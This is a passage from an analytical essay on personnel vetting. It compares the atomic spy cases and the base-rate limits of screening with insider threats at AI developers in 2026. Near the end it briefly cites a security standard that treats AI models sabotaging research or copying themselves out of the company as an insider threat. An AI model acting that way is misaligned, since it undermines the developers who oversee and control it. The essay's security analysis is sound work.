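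The losses in individual cases are well documented. Harwell lost Davison permanently and went without Peierls's advice for about six years. Condon lost a clearance and two university posts. MI5's files and the scientists' own accounts show how much time officials spent watching people who had apparently done nothing wrong.

The effect on recruitment is mostly inferred. World History Commons' *AAAS Defends Edward Condon from HUAC, 1948* reproduces an April 1948 letter from three Harvard and MIT professors defending Condon. They predicted that such persecution would make reputable scientists reluctant to work for the government. Kassimeris and Price think it highly likely that security rules kept other innocent people out of atomic science. They also think Britain may have lost talented foreign-born scientists as a result. Both inferences are reasonable, but neither Kassimeris and Price nor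 Wang gives a figure.

Such a figure would be hard to produce. A physicist who decided not to apply to Harwell left no record there, and one who was turned down often got no explanation. A strict recruitment rule would also have made the official count look better, because people Harwell never hired could not be among the twelve it later had to move. Historians would need to compare how many foreign-born physicists applied before and after 1950, and separate the effect of vetting from that of better pay in industry and the appeal of open research at universities.

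## What screening can detect: the record against known spies

The burden on scientists and laboratories would be easier to justify if screening had kept spies out. But employers screen people for several reasons, and a check can serve one of them well and another badly. It can detect people who are already spying, deter people from spying, or exclude those who haven't spied but seem likely to. It can also reassure others, such as an ally or a legislature, that the employer takes security seriously.

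Detection is easier to test than exclusion or reassurance, because the history of each known spy includes how investigators found them. Judging exclusion requires asking whether the later rules would have turned the spies away, and how many harmless people they would also have turned away. Reassurance depends on what the audience can see. In March 1950 the FBI suggested that a foreign government clearing a scientist for American atomic work should send a report documenting the clearance and a questionnaire the scientist had completed. Those documents would have been more reassuring than Britain's word alone about Fuchs, even if they had caught nobody.

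Deterrence is the hardest to measure. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, noted that investigators knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946. That summer, Congress passed the law requiring FBI investigations, so the new checks may have deterred people from spying. But defectors had just exposed the Soviet networks in North America, which would also have reduced spying, and a count of known cases leaves out uncaught spies. An August 1950 memorandum by AFSA, the codebreaking agency, stated that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic ring, but Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who had given the Soviet Union information about the bomb, was still free.

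### Applying the later rules to the atomic spies

A positive inquiry would probably have uncovered Fuchs's communism if investigators had asked the right people. Herbert Skinner had known him at Bristol University in the 1930s. In June 1950 he told MI5's interrogator that Fuchs had been "clearly a Communist" there, according to MI5 files that Coldspur quotes. Skinner was speaking with hindsight, after the trial, but Fuchs's confession also described most of his early English contacts as left-wing. His later colleagues would have helped much less. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, said that if Fuchs was a spy, he had "played his role absolutely perfectly".

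Nunn May had spent his life in Britain, so investigators could have checked his past more easily than a German refugee's. Some of his colleagues knew he belonged to the Communist Party, and a few interviews might well have revealed this.

David Greenglass, an American machinist, would have been the easiest to identify. He joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16 and mixed widely with communists until he entered the Army, which sent him to Los Alamos in 1944. FBI agents asking about him in his old neighbourhood would very likely have heard about his communist ties. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's 1950 criteria, his League membership would have created a presumption that he was a risk.

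Hall is the hardest case for screening. He was 18 when he came to Los Alamos from Harvard in early 1944, and he did not approach the Soviets until that autumn. Investigators screening him when he arrived could have found that he had left-wing friends, but he had not yet planned to spy.

Under the later rules, three of the four would therefore probably have faced an objection, but officials might not have acted on it in wartime. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pointed out that the Soviet Union was then an ally, and that Army security officers spent much of their effort looking for German, Italian and Japanese agents. The officers also had to keep the project's existence secret, so they could not concentrate on the few people who knew the most. Tens of thousands of workers had to start before thorough checks were possible.

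Fuchs and Nunn May would probably have been admitted anyway, because Britain tolerated communist scientists during the war. Greenglass is the most likely to have been refused, because the Army could easily have replaced him with another machinist. Hall would probably have passed the screening.

The way the Soviets recruited supports the case for excluding communists from work on the bomb. Their officers approached Nunn May because they knew he was a communist and a key scientist, and they chose Greenglass partly because of his communist past. But party membership was poor evidence that someone was a spy. By official estimates, the United States still had several tens of thousands of communists in 1951, and very few of them had ever spied.

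### How investigators found the atomic spies

Routine screening caught none of the four. A defector exposed Nunn May, and decrypted cables exposed Fuchs, whose arrest led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and then to Greenglass.

Even with Fuchs in prison, tracing his American contacts took months. An FBI agent reached London the day after the arrest, but British officials would not let him question Fuchs, and he went home in March. The Bureau complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search. When its officers interviewed Fuchs in late May, he identified Gold from photographs.

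The decrypted cables also pointed to Hall. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess, and the cables were too secret to use in court. He was never charged, and the public learned of his role only when the government released the cables in the mid-1990s, according to Pruitt at History.com.

Old records did help once investigators had a suspect, as the captured German list and the Canadian notebook did in Fuchs's case.

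### Bruno Pontecorvo

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian Jewish physicist, trained in Rome under Enrico Fermi. He moved to Paris in 1936 and secretly joined the Communist Party there in August 1939. When Germany invaded France, he escaped to the United States, where he worked for an oil-surveying company in Tulsa, Oklahoma. In September 1942, FBI agents searched his house while he was away and found communist literature.

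The British atomic team in Montreal was about to hire Pontecorvo. *Atomic secrets and governmental lies* (Turchetti, 2003) reports that Edward Appleton, who ran the government's scientific research department, did not want another foreigner but gave way because physicists were scarce. The FBI sent three reports on Pontecorvo to British Security Co-ordination, the New York office responsible for vetting him. Turchetti dates them to February 1943 and Coldspur to March. The office cleared him on 3 March. Roger Hollis of MI5 later concluded that the officer who cleared him could not have seen the reports, because of "some slip" in the organisation. The office's records did not survive the end of the war.

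The FBI had found the relevant information, but the British lost it. Pontecorvo became an expert on heavy-water reactors in Canada, took British citizenship in 1948, and started at Harwell early the next year, after a further security inquiry had found nothing. When MPs later asked why nobody had discovered his communist relatives, the Minister of Supply, George Strauss, said he did not think questions about such connections would come early in a screening, particularly for a man who had left Europe in 1940 (Hansard (1950)), and one MP wondered what else there was to ask about.

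MI5 received its first clear warning in December 1949, when the FBI reported that Pontecorvo had links to communism. In February an American official told Cockcroft, Harwell's director, that Pontecorvo and his family were communists, and in March MI6 passed on a similar report from Sweden. Pontecorvo told Arnold, the security officer, that he had communist relatives but was not a communist himself. Arnold judged him a potential risk because he had access to top secret information.

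Officials refused him a promotion and encouraged him to take a new physics chair at Liverpool University. He could also have stayed at Harwell without access to secret papers. Skinner had introduced him to Liverpool's vice-chancellor on 18 January, before the American official's warning, and Coldspur suspects that MI5 had already arranged the move without recording it. That is possible, but Liverpool also had ordinary reasons to look for a physicist.

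On 13 July 1950 the British embassy in Washington told MI5 that the FBI was asking about Pontecorvo and had sent three messages about him in 1943. MI5 learned of the messages more than seven years late. Kim Philby, by then MI6's representative in Washington, said he had been unable to find them.

Pontecorvo accepted the Liverpool post on 24 July and left for a holiday in Italy the next day. At the end of August he wrote to Harwell that he was having trouble with his car. He then flew with his wife and three sons through Stockholm to Helsinki, and went on to the Soviet Union. Harwell did not start looking for him until 21 September.

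Nobody has proved that Bruno Pontecorvo spied, but his biographer, the physicist Frank Close, thinks it likely. Somebody gave the Soviets blueprints of the Canadian reactor and samples of uranium, and Pontecorvo's family left so suddenly that they abandoned their belongings in England. Close believes that Philby warned Moscow of the FBI's interest, as he explains in the newspaper report *Kim Philby ‘tipped off USSR’ as FBI closed in on nuclear physicist*. But *Half-Life* (2015), a review of the biography in Physics Today, notes that Close himself considers the spying unproven.

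In *Half-Life*, a review for a CIA journal, Ehrman rejects Close's case. He notes that Pontecorvo's name appears neither in the decrypted cables nor in the published material from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected. This is some evidence that Pontecorvo was not a spy, but many cover names in the cables remain unidentified. In *Tinker, tailor, physicist, spy?*, Turchetti (2015) adds that the Soviet rings in North America recruited mostly English-speaking party members, who might not have trusted an Italian newcomer. A spy who had been warned might leave suddenly, but so might an innocent man who had panicked.

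Pontecorvo told reporters in 1955 that persecution of communists and pressure from the security services during vetting had driven him out. He also cited misgivings about work on nuclear weapons, according to Turney (2015) in *Half Life*. Turchetti takes the claim of pressure seriously, describing Pontecorvo as terrified by March 1950 and increasingly worried as he followed news of arrests from Italy that summer. The claim is plausible because Pontecorvo had hidden his party membership and could expect a scandal if it came out.

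On the other hand, he was speaking in the Soviet Union and had good reason to deny spying. He also had a safe university job waiting for him. Ehrman thinks he simply decided that a communist would be better off in the Soviet Union. He probably left in 1950 because he was under pressure, and he went there because of his politics.

His flight did damage whether or not he had spied. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy assumed the Soviets now had everything he knew. His skill in detecting uranium may have been especially useful to them, Turchetti thinks, because their programme was short of ore. But British officials, anxious about their talks with Washington, said his access to secrets had been limited. As with Davison, a move to a university could not erase what he already knew.

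Turchetti argues that if the FBI's reports on Bruno Pontecorvo had reached his British file in 1943, Britain would have excluded him from its atomic project and lost his work on reactors. That is uncertain, since the project admitted other known communists.

### Spies who held clearances

Later spies more often acted for money or under blackmail than for a cause, and they passed much more elaborate checks. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow from 1954 to 1956, was gay. The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5* describes how the KGB photographed him in a compromising situation, blackmailed him into spying, and also paid him. He kept spying after he returned to the Admiralty in London, where he passed positive vetting. He had a flat and clothes that he could not have afforded on a clerk's salary. Information from Soviet defectors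 led to his arrest in 1962. A tribunal under Lord Radcliffe cleared the ministers he had worked for and placed little blame on individual officials.

Geoffrey Prime was already a Soviet spy when he joined GCHQ in 1968. He had offered his services to the Soviets earlier that year, while serving in the Royal Air Force in Berlin, and he passed repeated vetting. He was caught in 1982 only because his wife told police about his spying after they arrested him for sexually assaulting girls. In 1983 the Security Commission found that the vetting had missed serious problems in his private life, and recommended stricter vetting and a trial of the polygraph.

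Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years before he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. His betrayal led to the execution of at least ten of the agency's Soviet sources. He drank heavily, and he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. In its 1994 report, the Senate intelligence committee blamed the CIA for tolerating his drinking and carelessness, and for taking years to examine his finances properly. When investigators did examine them, they found that large bank deposits had followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. This is the best example in this section of ordinary background evidence helping to catch a spy, but investigators looked for it only because the CIA had been losing sources.

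Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to the Soviets in 1979. He spied intermittently until 2001, when the FBI arrested him after buying a file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer. Before it obtained the file, the FBI had spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that Hanssen had not been especially clever. The inspector general blamed weak internal security at the FBI, noting that the agency had never given Hanssen a polygraph test and had paid little attention to how he used its computers.

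The US Defense Department's personnel security researchers have studied Americans known to have spied since 1947. They found that most held a clearance when they began spying, and that few had taken their jobs in order to spy. An initial background check could not have detected spying that had not started, though it might have found weaknesses that mattered later. The studies cannot show how many of the people turned away by vetting would have spied, so they do not prove that initial checks are useless.

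The polygraph was meant to reveal what background checks missed. It records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for reactions that suggest lying. But innocent people may react strongly because they are frightened, and a calm or trained liar may pass. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying.

### Why most people a check flags are innocent

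Spies are so rare that even an accurate check mostly flags people who are not spies. If an employer has 10,000 staff, ten of whom are spies, a check that flags 80 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of everyone else would flag eight spies and about 500 other people. These numbers are invented and generous to the check, since wartime vetting stopped none of the four atomic spies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
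|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other staff | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Everyone | about 508 | about 9,492 | 10,000 |

A flagged employee has roughly a one in 63 chance of being a spy, up from one in 1,000 before the check. That is a good reason to look further but a very poor reason to dismiss someone. An employer who dismissed everyone the check flagged would lose about 500 innocent people and still employ two spies.

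The US National Research Council used the same staff numbers in a 2003 report on the polygraph. It estimated that a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten spies would flag about 1,600 people. Examiners could raise the threshold for flagging someone and flag only about 40, but then eight of the ten spies would pass.

### Repeat checks, need to know and monitoring

In the invented example, the employer could give the 508 flagged people a second, equally accurate check. It would flag about six of the eight spies and 25 of the innocent people, so about one in five of those flagged twice would be a spy. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. MI5 repeatedly investigated Davison, for example, but always came back to the same point, his parents in the Soviet Union.

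Repeating a check every few years is also a way to notice people who change after they are cleared. By 1980 Britain was reviewing positive vetting every five years, with annual checks in some cases, according to Lomas. A review could have picked up Ames's new wealth if anyone had followed it up. But false alarms also accumulate. If the example's check flagged a new random 5 per cent of innocent staff each time, five rounds would flag about 2,260 of them at least once.

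The need-to-know rule reduces the number of people who require close attention. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the wartime project, but that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping information. A check that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of people would produce about 10,000 false alarms across the whole project, but only 20 among 400 key staff, few enough to investigate properly. The rule also limits what a spy can take, if people follow it. Greenglass learned far more at Los Alamos than his job required.

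Monitoring means looking for signs of spying itself, such as unexplained money or unusual use of files. Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system to see whether it was investigating him, and a routine review of his searches might have exposed him. Gonzales writes that the United States has replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which automatically checks financial, criminal and public records. She also cites Lomas's finding of a "woeful record on aftercare" at Britain's present vetting agency, so a clearance in Britain may still depend largely on the initial investigation.

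Continuous vetting would have had a better chance against Ames than against the atomic spies. Nunn May took $500 from his Soviet contact and Greenglass took $850 for his wartime spying, sums too small to stand out in a bank account. Fuchs said he had tried to pass on mainly the results of his own work, so a record of the papers he read would have looked normal for a theorist.

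## Staff screening at AI developers in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are private employers, and no US law requires their staff to hold a clearance unless they handle classified information. Each company therefore largely decides whom to vet and what to ask. Export controls, which depend on nationality, and employment law, which makes secret inquiries difficult, limit that choice. In June 2026, export controls briefly stopped foreign staff at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, from using the company's newest models.

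### What an insider could take or damage

The most valuable thing to steal is an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can use the model without paying to train it or following the developer's rules. Training methods are also valuable because they would help a rival build its own model. Methods are harder to protect in one respect, because an employee can remember them, while weights are very large files that a company can watch for leaving its network.

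Developers also keep models that the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting these internal models, describes versions without safeguards that staff use for safety tests, and models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. A thief who took a version without safeguards would have none to bypass. An insider could also do harm without taking anything, for example by disabling the safeguards on a model that millions of people use.

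The essay puts the security of leading developers at about level 3 on a five-level scale devised by the research institute RAND. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the best-equipped states. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service would be an insider with a state's help, so level 3 security may not stop the kind of person vetting is mainly meant to find.

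Vetting only a developer's own employees would leave out contractors who have access to its models. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, through access the company had given an outside contractor.

### What developers say about screening

Most leading developers have published a policy on the severe risks of their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found twelve such policies, eleven of which covered the security of model weights. Developers promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous, but they describe it mainly as information security.

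The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew on its members' practices for its advice on insiders. Its *Issue Brief* recommends giving people only the access they need for their work, requiring two or more administrators to approve critical actions, logging what staff do, and training them to notice threats. These measures all apply after a person has joined, and the brief does not mention background checks.

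Anthropic was unusually open about a gap in its protection. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, excluded from its main security standard any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. The company has since rewritten the policy, and the exclusion did not mean Anthropic had no controls on these employees. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, which would slow anyone trying to copy a large file.

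The security measures in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, include background checks on employees and contractors who could access a model's unreleased weights. A company that signs the code may use other measures if they work as well.

OpenAI's job advertisement for a Personnel Security Specialist describes a role managing clearance requests for employees on classified government contracts. Government investigators therefore vet some of OpenAI's staff for their work on these contracts, not for their access to the company's own secrets.

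OpenAI also conducts its own investigations of staff. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the hiring of insider-threat specialists, describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US clearance. The investigator would use computer logs, access records, public information and interviews to build a picture of each case. The base salary was $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI had advertised a similar job that required only three years' experience and paid $140,000 to $275,000. Anthropic was advertising for someone to conduct sensitive interviews in insider cases.

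The number of counterintelligence jobs at AI developers is growing quickly from a low base. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Huxiu reports that OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. These figures measure effort, and they may have risen because threats grew, the companies grew, or the companies started with too few investigators.

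Developers have published much less about vetting itself. An outsider cannot easily learn how far they look into an applicant's past, which jobs require a deeper check, how often they repeat checks, how many people fail or whether anyone can appeal. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a spy could use the details to prepare. But a company could publish how many people it vets and how many it refuses without helping a spy.

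### Who can see what inside OpenAI

Developers also disagree with some of their staff about how well the companies restrict access. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has installed fingerprint readers in its offices and uses a need-to-know rule it calls "information tenting". The rule limits which employees can see sensitive projects and where they may discuss them.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices gave Reuters a less favourable account, published in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. Staff had raised security concerns with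 senior leaders and the board since before late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI may protect its weights well while leaving its training methods visible to many more people than need them. The company seems to accept that its security needed improvement, since one of the sources said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

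### Linwei Ding and the Google files

The best-established insider case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he had uploaded confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI models, but did not include model weights.

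Prosecutors said that Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. They also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China to make it look as if he was at work. By the time he resigned in December 2023, he was running a start-up in China. Google learned that he had presented himself as the start-up's chief executive at an investors' event in Beijing, then searched his network records and found the earlier uploads.

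A background check in 2019 could not have found a theft that began in 2022, but monitoring could have. Google had the records it needed to detect the first uploads but took more than a year and a half to find them.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, has had more publicity and is much less settled. OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September 2026. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it has found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

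Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid a small circuit board and microphone, wrapped in toilet paper, around 28 September. They have published a still from a 5 October security video that they say shows him looking behind the television. They also allege that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. They say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who, according to AsiaOne, had tried to recruit him for a new AI company.

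The prosecution and defence explain the arrested OpenAI engineer's travel plans differently. Xiao (2026), in *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, reports that he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. Prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for his wife's and child's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the flight was cancelled. His lawyers answer that the service member is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, reports that they have also called the allegations "wholly out of character".

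Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that on 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. On 24 November Tse reversed that decision and ordered Alfozan released on a $1 million bond. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Tse remarked that there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. He meant that the government had charged Alfozan only with intercepting conversations. No court has found that Alfozan planted the device or worked for a foreign government.

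An ordinary background check would probably have found little against him. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). He was also a part-time partner in a fund that invested in Middle Eastern technology. A more thorough investigator might have asked about the fund, but many honest engineers have business ties to the country they came from.

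Developers also investigate leaks that have nothing to do with spying. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after one such inquiry, according to Huxiu.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

US export rules treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to China.

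The deemed-export rules do not count American citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born. The rules would therefore not have restricted Alfozan, who had a green card. They would restrict a Chinese student who had arrived the year before, even if he had no contact with any government. The rules are designed to control where technology goes, and are a poor way to judge who might steal it.

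It is also unclear how much of a developer's work export controls cover. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended them to some model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. But a model's answers can still be controlled information. A researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon may receive instructions that the law forbids the company to show to a foreigner, and the company cannot always know this before the model answers.

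Companies in other industries have managed similar problems for decades with a *technology control plan*, a set of written rules for who may access controlled technology, how those people are screened and how their access is logged. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans. The article argues that AI developers need to log staff prompts and model outputs, because file-access logs would miss controlled information that a model generates.

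If a foreign employee's work involves controlled technology, the company may have to apply for a licence for that person and include their résumé for officials to assess. The employee cannot do the controlled work until officials grant the licence. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Separate rules on military technology are stricter, and under those rules officials normally refuse applications for Chinese nationals.

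For certain transfers, even the military rules let an organisation screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern instead of relying on nationality. These contacts include regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with government agents. Such screening takes more work than checking a passport, but it is based on what a person has done.

### California's law on background reports

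Most leading American AI developers are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer asks an outside firm for an investigative report on someone. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He argued that an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. His argument is fair for information that might warn a spy that investigators had noticed a particular contact, but most of a background report is about jobs, addresses, debts and court records.

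A company can legally vet applicants and ask about their foreign contacts, but the law makes it difficult for a private investigator to conduct a thorough secret inquiry. Federal agencies could avoid this problem by doing the sensitive checks themselves and giving the company only a recommendation, though an applicant might then lose a job without learning why.

### The licence requirement of June 2026

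On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships could include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence and running joint security tests. The memorandum did not specify which employees the agencies would check, what they would look for or whether anyone could appeal.

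A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a blunter approach and ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the department's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The department also threatened the company with criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

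Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

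Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its foreign staff, some of whom had presumably helped to build the models, lost access to them.

The order was legally new in several ways. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that since 2009 it had advised companies that letting people use software remotely was not an export. A licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country, also had no precedent. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

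Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, and neither did "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had by then promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

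Officials were worried about what outsiders could do with the models, and Anthropic's staff seem to have been caught in a dispute about releasing them. The staff's trustworthiness had little to do with the episode, and officials readmitted the foreign employees to Mythos 5 as a group. But the order showed that the government was willing to cut off a company's foreign employees overnight, and the withdrawal applied only to those two models.

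According to a report in *The Information* cited by Just Security, some officials had also proposed barring foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI in early June. Alfozan's arrest revived the argument. The arrest came six days after the 3 October deadline for the partnerships that were supposed to offer help with vetting.

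### How many researchers a nationality rule would affect

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom would need a deemed-export licence.

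MacroPolo, another research group, found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. It also found that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. Most people with a first degree from a Chinese university grew up in China, but many of these researchers have since become American citizens or permanent residents. Conference authors also include academics, so their backgrounds may differ from those of staff at AI developers.

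AI developers do not publish how many of their staff are neither citizens nor permanent residents, or how many of those are Chinese, though these figures matter most for export rules. The effect of a restriction would depend heavily on its wording. A rule against anyone born abroad could remove a large part of a research team, while a rule based on the deemed-export definition would affect fewer people, many of them probably recent recruits.

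Restrictions could also drive away people they did not cover. A researcher with a choice of employers might avoid a country where the government could suspend her access at any time, and China is actively recruiting. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign recruits a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them. Citizenship would exempt them from the deemed-export rules, but it would not show whether any of them was a spy.

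## Which atomic lessons apply to AI developers

Policy writers often compare advanced AI with nuclear technology. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the US government set hazard levels for models, as it does for nuclear facilities, and station federal examiners inside the companies. It contains no plan for vetting staff, so someone can accept the nuclear comparison without wanting more vetting. An argument for vetting based on the atomic precedent needs four premises:

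1. AI secrets could do about as much harm in a rival's hands as atomic secrets could.
2. Insiders are one of the main ways a rival could get them.
3. Screening insiders makes theft less likely.
4. Developers can bear the loss of talent that screening causes.

Most current proposals draw on modern regulation and clearance procedures, not on the atomic spy cases. Any lessons for AI developers from the reforms of 1946 to 1954 are therefore mostly inferred.

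### Whether the secrets are comparable

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown's CSET, warns that the Chinese government could quickly adapt stolen model weights for its own purposes. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased models, which could strengthen China's military and economy.

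Stealing a model's weights is in one respect worse than what Fuchs did. The Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and years of work to make a bomb after receiving his information. A thief who copies the weights has the finished model and needs only enough computing power to run it.

But AI secrets lose value faster than atomic ones. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, whereas a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. Its dangerous abilities may outlast its commercial value, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. The first premise is therefore plausible for models with such abilities and for the most advanced unreleased models, but not for most of what a developer's staff know.

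Taking away someone's access to secret work should protect AI developers better than it protected Harwell. Davison's knowledge of the bomb stayed useful for years after he left Harwell, whereas an AI researcher who lost access would probably know much less of value a year or two later. AI developers therefore also have less reason to restrict where former staff travel or work.

### How much of the risk comes from insiders

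Even perfect vetting would leave AI developers open to many kinds of attack. The Soviet Union got its atomic secrets from people inside the project, but someone on another continent could steal model weights by hacking. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a RAND list of nine categories of attack on AI systems. One is human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. Others include software attacks, eavesdropping, physical break-ins and tampering with suppliers' equipment. The number of categories does not show how likely each is, and an insider can make several of the others easier.

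AI developers face threats from insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about people applying for jobs under false identities and about possible pressure on staff from foreign states and competitors. Identity checks would help with the first problem but not the second, and they would not have caught Fuchs or Nunn May, who used their real names.

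The motives are probably different too. The atomic spies mostly acted out of conviction, while Linwei Ding was building his own company when he took Google's files. If money and coercion are now the usual motives, investigators will learn more from an applicant's debts, business interests and exposure to threats than from their politics. This conclusion is tentative because there are few proven cases at AI developers.

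Some advocates of tighter security think there have been many more thefts. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". He did not identify a theft. One of the lapses his firm described, staff working on laptops in a nearby Starbucks, was careless rather than disloyal.

AI developers also have a kind of insider that Harwell never had, the AI model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as an insider threat. Vetting staff does not reduce this threat, but limits on access and outgoing data could help against both people and models.

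### How well a company can screen

The atomic record supports the third premise only weakly. Routine screening caught none of the four spies, although three of them would probably have drawn an objection under the later rules. Spies are also so rare that most of the people a check flags will be innocent.

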